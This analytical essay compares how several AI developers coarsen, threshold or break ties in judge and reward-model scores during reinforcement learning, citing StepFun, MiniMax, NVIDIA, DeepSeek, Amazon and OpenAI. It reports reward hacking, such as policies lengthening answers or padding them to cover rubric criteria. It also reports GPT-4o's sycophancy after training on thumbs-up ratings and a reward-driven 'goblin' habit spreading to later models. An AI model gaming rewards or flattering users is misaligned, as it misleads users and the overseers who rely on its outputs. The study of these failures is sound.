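More recent models often learn from a judge that assigns grades. StepFun, a Chinese company, trained a research agent with a judge that checked each report against a list of criteria. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the judge at first had three grades. StepFun found that strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other two. It therefore merged the middle grade into one of its neighbors:

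| Grade | Original value | New value, desirable features | New value, faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faults have negative weights, so a partial fault now lowers the score as much as a full one, and a partial success adds nothing. StepFun's reasons are that the policy should not be rewarded for low-quality work and that a clearer signal speeds up training.

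For a desirable feature, the new rule removes the 0.5 change in value when a judge switches between "not" and "partially", but doubles the change from 0.5 to 1 when it switches between "partially" and "fully". Measured by squared change, the rule reduces noise only if the first kind of switch is more than three times as common as the second. StepFun's explanation does not distinguish between the two. It also concerns disagreement between judges, but the policy learned from a single judge, whose errors may be consistent enough to exploit.

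*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a judge with five grades for questions that have a known answer. For open-ended tasks, the judge compares each answer with a reference and returns −1 for worse, 0 for similar and 1 for better. The 0 score creates a neutral zone, but its width depends on what the judge rates as similar in each case.

The coarse grades did not prevent reward hacking. MiniMax's judges gave longer answers higher grades regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The company trained the judges on more varied data and on adversarial examples, but corrections made before policy training often failed once the policy began to adapt. It therefore monitored answer length throughout policy training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better. The coarse grades may have slowed the reward hacking, but testing this would require a parallel run on continuous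 scores.

NVIDIA instead broke ties in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). A judge gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the helpfulness scores are equal, the training program adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first score and subtracts the same amount from the second. The ranking has no middle value, so this always breaks the tie. If both answers score 4 and the judge ranks them 3, a slight preference for the first, they end up with 4.5 and 3.5, so that slight preference counts as much as a full point of helpfulness. The judge compares each answer with two others from its group, showing it first in one comparison and second in the other, and the answer's reward is the average of its two scores. This reduces the effect of a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but not of a bias towards some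 feature of the text.

NVIDIA used a threshold to control length. The shortest answer in a group gets a bonus of 0.5 only if its quality score is at or above the group's 80th percentile, so that the policy does not learn to write short, poor answers. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy, but a separate adjustment also favored shorter answers, so the threshold may be only partly responsible for this result. NVIDIA kept both the bonus and the method of combining scores for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which suggests that its developers were satisfied with them.

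### Discarding close pairs at DeepSeek

DeepSeek applied a deadband to the training data for one of its reward models (*DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The developers averaged the four judgments and kept a pair only if the score difference exceeded 1, "to ensure meaningful distinctions". They also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, and ended up with 66,000 pairs.

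The rewards were still unsafe to optimize for long, even with the deadband and the binary safety labels. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues conclude that tasks without a reliable reward remain an open problem for large-scale reinforcement learning. Their deadband removed pairs on which the judge showed no clear preference, but it would have kept any pair on which the judge showed a strong one.

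By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had dropped reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model itself now judges answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write answers and to judge them. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations. But it also replaced a stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from specialist models, so comparing the two generations cannot isolate the effect of the new judge.

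### Three treatments in one training pipeline

Amazon's developers handled scores differently at different stages of training the same model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, generally ordered from rewards that are hard to exploit to those that are easy to exploit.

The instruction-following stage used a binary reward, given only when an answer met every criterion on a list. These lists averaged 2.7 criteria in the multi-turn data. Accuracy on the IFBench test rose from 63.8% to 77.8%, and responses became shorter. When the developers added optional criteria, bringing the total to about ten, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that covered as many criteria as possible. The developers therefore left out the optional criteria, which they called a source of noise and length bias. This problem relates more to the choice of criteria than to the number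 of reward levels.

In the web search stage, the judge scored answers from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and it sometimes gave the same answer different scores. The developers stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, rather than making the scores coarser, so that a lead of 0.1 would no longer count as much as a lead of 1.0.

They tested this choice with two otherwise identical runs. The share of held-out questions answered correctly ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% during training without the division, and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it. The run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation. Accounts of production models rarely include such a control. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows that a noisy score can be useful without a threshold if small gaps between scores stay small.

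The last stage used the raw scores of a Skywork reward model, although Chang and colleagues call such scores unbounded and noisy. To limit length, they reduced the scores of overlong answers, but only if the scores were positive. This threshold of zero is arbitrary for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons. Even the preferred answers in the dataset that supplied the prompts averaged −4.23, so the penalty would not have applied to a typical one, though the policy's own answers may have scored higher. The policy's win rate on creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0% during this stage, which shows that raw scores can work in a short final stage but not that they work better than coarse ones.

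### Binary feedback and sycophancy in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several possible causes of the model's sycophancy, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that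 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The ratings had only two levels, so users could not express small, accidental differences in quality. Two-level ratings do not correct a bias that users share. If 80% of users like a flattering answer and 70% like a candid one, then with one vote on each, only the flattering answer gets a thumbs-up 24% of the time, only the candid one does 14% of the time, and the other 62% of cases are ties. More votes make the wrong ranking more certain. With 100 votes on each answer, the flattering one comes out ahead about 95% of the time. Methods that train directly on binary labels, such as KTO and BCO, would learn the same preference.

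OpenAI does not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Users had not rated the new answers the model wrote during training, so a reward model presumably predicted the ratings, possibly as continuous scores. The case is therefore evidence that binary labels can carry a bias into training, but it does not show whether binarizing the predicted scores would have reduced the damage.

OpenAI's trials with a small number of users before release relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and those users seemed to like the new model. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

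Withdrawing the update restored the earlier, more balanced behavior, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. Because OpenAI withdrew all the changes together, the rollback does not show how much the ratings contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the ratings.

### How the goblins spread

The evidence is more specific for ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which OpenAI traced to its reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Usage data supported this, as the personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other answers. Some of that difference may come from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, or from the kind of user who chose it.

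OpenAI's audit of the reward found a preference for creature words such as "goblin", but OpenAI does not report how much these words raised the score, so it is unclear whether the difference would have fallen within a deadband. Viswanathan and colleagues planted a similar bias, a preference for hedging, in an experiment. Clustering the scores limited the bias, but the policy still hedged somewhat more than before.

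A coarser reward would also have affected only one of the ways the habit spread. The reward applied only to the "Nerdy" personality, yet mentions of goblins also rose in answers without that personality. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which could teach the habit directly to later models. It found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

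OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 was never offered with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model in Codex, its programming tool, to avoid mentioning goblins.
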